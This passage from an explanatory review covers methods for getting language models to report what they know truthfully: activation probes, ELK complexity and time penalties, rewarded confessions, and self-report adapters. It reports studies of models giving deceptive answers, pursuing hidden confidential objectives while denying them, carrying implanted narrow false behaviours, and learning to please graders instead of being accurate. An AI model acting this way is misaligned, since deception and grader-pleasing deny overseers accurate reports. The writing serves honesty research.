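The theorem covers methods that use only the model's behaviour, so a developer might get around it by examining the model's activations. Truth probes, the simple formulas described earlier, seem to detect more than how plausible a sentence sounds. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some datasets where the true statements tended to be less likely text.

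Probes can also work on kinds of statements they weren't trained on. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts worked on statements joined by "and", and somewhat less well on those joined by "or". *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a probe to one model, Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish–English translations, then applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions. The probe scored a true statement above a false one between 94% and 100% of the time, depending on the version. But with a threshold strict enough to accept only 1% of false statements, it typically accepted just half of the true ones.

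*Telling FIBS* (2026) gives an example closer to a contested question. Qwen3.5-397B explained twice why Hong Kong's district council elections in late 2019 became politically significant, once deceptively and once truthfully. On a scale from 0 to 100, a judge gave the deceptive answer 85 and the truthful one 8. The researchers then asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, filled in "Yes" as its reply, and applied a probe. The probe separated the two answers, scoring the deceptive one −4.84 and the truthful one −15.93. However, this is a single pair of answers, and the model evidently had the truthful account available, since it gave it once. A model that has learned a false account may show no such difference.

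The ambiguity between truth and the evaluator's view can also reappear inside the model. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) discusses the possibility that probes detect commonly held beliefs. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe fitted only on examples where the truth and the prescribed answer coincide could be detecting either one, and testing it on more such examples will not show which. Adding labelled examples where the two differed let a probe recover the truth perfectly in the study's main test.

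For political claims, those examples would be cases where the fact-checkers were wrong and the developer knows it. They matter because Canavan and colleagues found that a probe trained on number comparisons followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. A developer could also include a probe's score in the reward, but training might then change the activations the probe reads without making the answers more honest.

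### Making honesty the easier policy

Another approach is to penalise some property of the dishonest policy other than its answers. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complexity, because the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, whereas the direct translator only has to map the system's representations to the things people ask about. But they object that this translation gets more complex as the system does. If a system represents the world in terms of atoms, translating its knowledge into a statement about a diamond could be more complicated than simulating a person.

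"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers penalising computation time somewhat more promising. The translator can reuse conclusions the system has already reached, while the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning. But if that reasoning is easy to simulate, the advantage disappears.

A developer can also look for inconsistencies between answers. Suppose a model reads the same employment figures twice, once labelled as California's and once as an invented country's, with all other evidence equivalent. If it reports job losses only for the invented country, it may be predicting what fact-checkers would say about California. Christiano and colleagues think checks of this kind could help, but a dishonest reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent too. All these objections describe worst-case systems for which a penalty would fail, but they don't establish that real models work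 that way.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose building the distinction between truth and opinion into the training data. Their system would record "Dube wrote that the effect was close to zero" as a fact about what someone wrote. It would treat "The effect was close to zero" as a separate statement of unknown truth, and estimate its probability as part of explaining why Dube wrote what he did. Users would ask about the second statement. Training would never reward the system for the effects of its answers on the world, such as whether they please anyone.

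This design is theoretical, and Bengio and colleagues give no algorithm for sorting the data. They acknowledge that the design does not fully solve ELK, because a system might contain knowledge it cannot express in statements. Friedl and colleagues say their results apply to this kind of system too.

Errors shared by many sources would also remain a problem. If hundreds of articles deny that the wage rise cost jobs, their authors may be right, or they may share a political outlook. The system would have to work out which explanation fits better, and its conclusion would depend on its data and starting assumptions. Bengio and colleagues also offer no guarantee that it would converge on moral truth.

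### Rewarding admissions

A developer can ask the model for a separate report after each answer and reward the report only for honestly admitting faults. Confessing then doesn't reduce the model's reward for the main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the report from the answer more completely by putting an honest persona in an adapter, a small set of added weights. The adapter is off while the model writes its main answer, so training the persona cannot change that answer.

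There is evidence that admitting faults can generalise. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short example conversations, without using a reward. In each one, the model answered a factual question, rightly or wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They then gave the model longer tasks with instructions it was told to keep confidential, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the extra cost.

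When questioned, the untrained model always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model almost always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. The detection score, which combines missed cases with false alarms and is 1 when perfect, rose from 0 to 0.98. But the trained model carried out its secret instructions as often as before. It could also read those instructions in its prompt, whereas a model that has learned a slant from raters has no such text to read.

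In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained an adapter that makes a model describe in plain language the behaviour it learned in fine-tuning, including false answers given only under a narrow condition. The adapter detected all seven behaviours they had implanted and produced roughly half as many false descriptions as an earlier adapter. A similar tool might reveal a political slant that came from fine-tuning, but a slant already present after pretraining could be harder to find.

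If the reward covers only the task, whether a model admits failure depends partly on chance. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that this behaviour was unstable across repeated runs of reinforcement learning. That is a reason to reward admissions directly, but the theorem also applies to that reward. A grader has to decide which admissions are correct, so the model may learn to admit only what the grader would regard as a fault. If the grader wrongly believes that the wage rise caused no job losses, a model that reported losses could earn a reward for withdrawing an accurate answer.

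### Must language models hallucinate?

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) uses the theory of incentives to argue for a different limit. It treats a model's components as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and competing to influence the answer. The Green–Laffont theorem implies that an auction in which honesty is always each bidder's best strategy, and which always selects the best outcome, cannot in general also balance its payments.

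Karpowicz concludes that when a model's components compete over a fact they all hold, the model cannot do all four of these things at once: report its knowledge truthfully, claim no more confidence than its components supply, draw on every relevant component, and give the best possible answer. "Contested" here refers to competition inside the model, so a question that people dispute politically need not meet the condition.

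The auction is a poor description of how real models are trained. Bidders have private interests and may gain by misreporting, whereas training adjusts all of a language model's components together to improve a single score. Karpowicz calls the auction setting idealised and adds two others. One combines probability forecasts, and the other analyses the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. He finds that a transformer's final answer carries more confidence than the separate contributions account for, and that the size of this excess depends on how the analyst divides up the network.

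That excess can accompany a correct answer as well as a false one, and Karpowicz says his results do not prove that every model or every answer must fail, so the paper's title overstates his theorem. A model that says it does not know how many jobs the wage rise eliminated has invented nothing, but in his framework it falls short in another way because it leaves out whatever it does know about the evidence.
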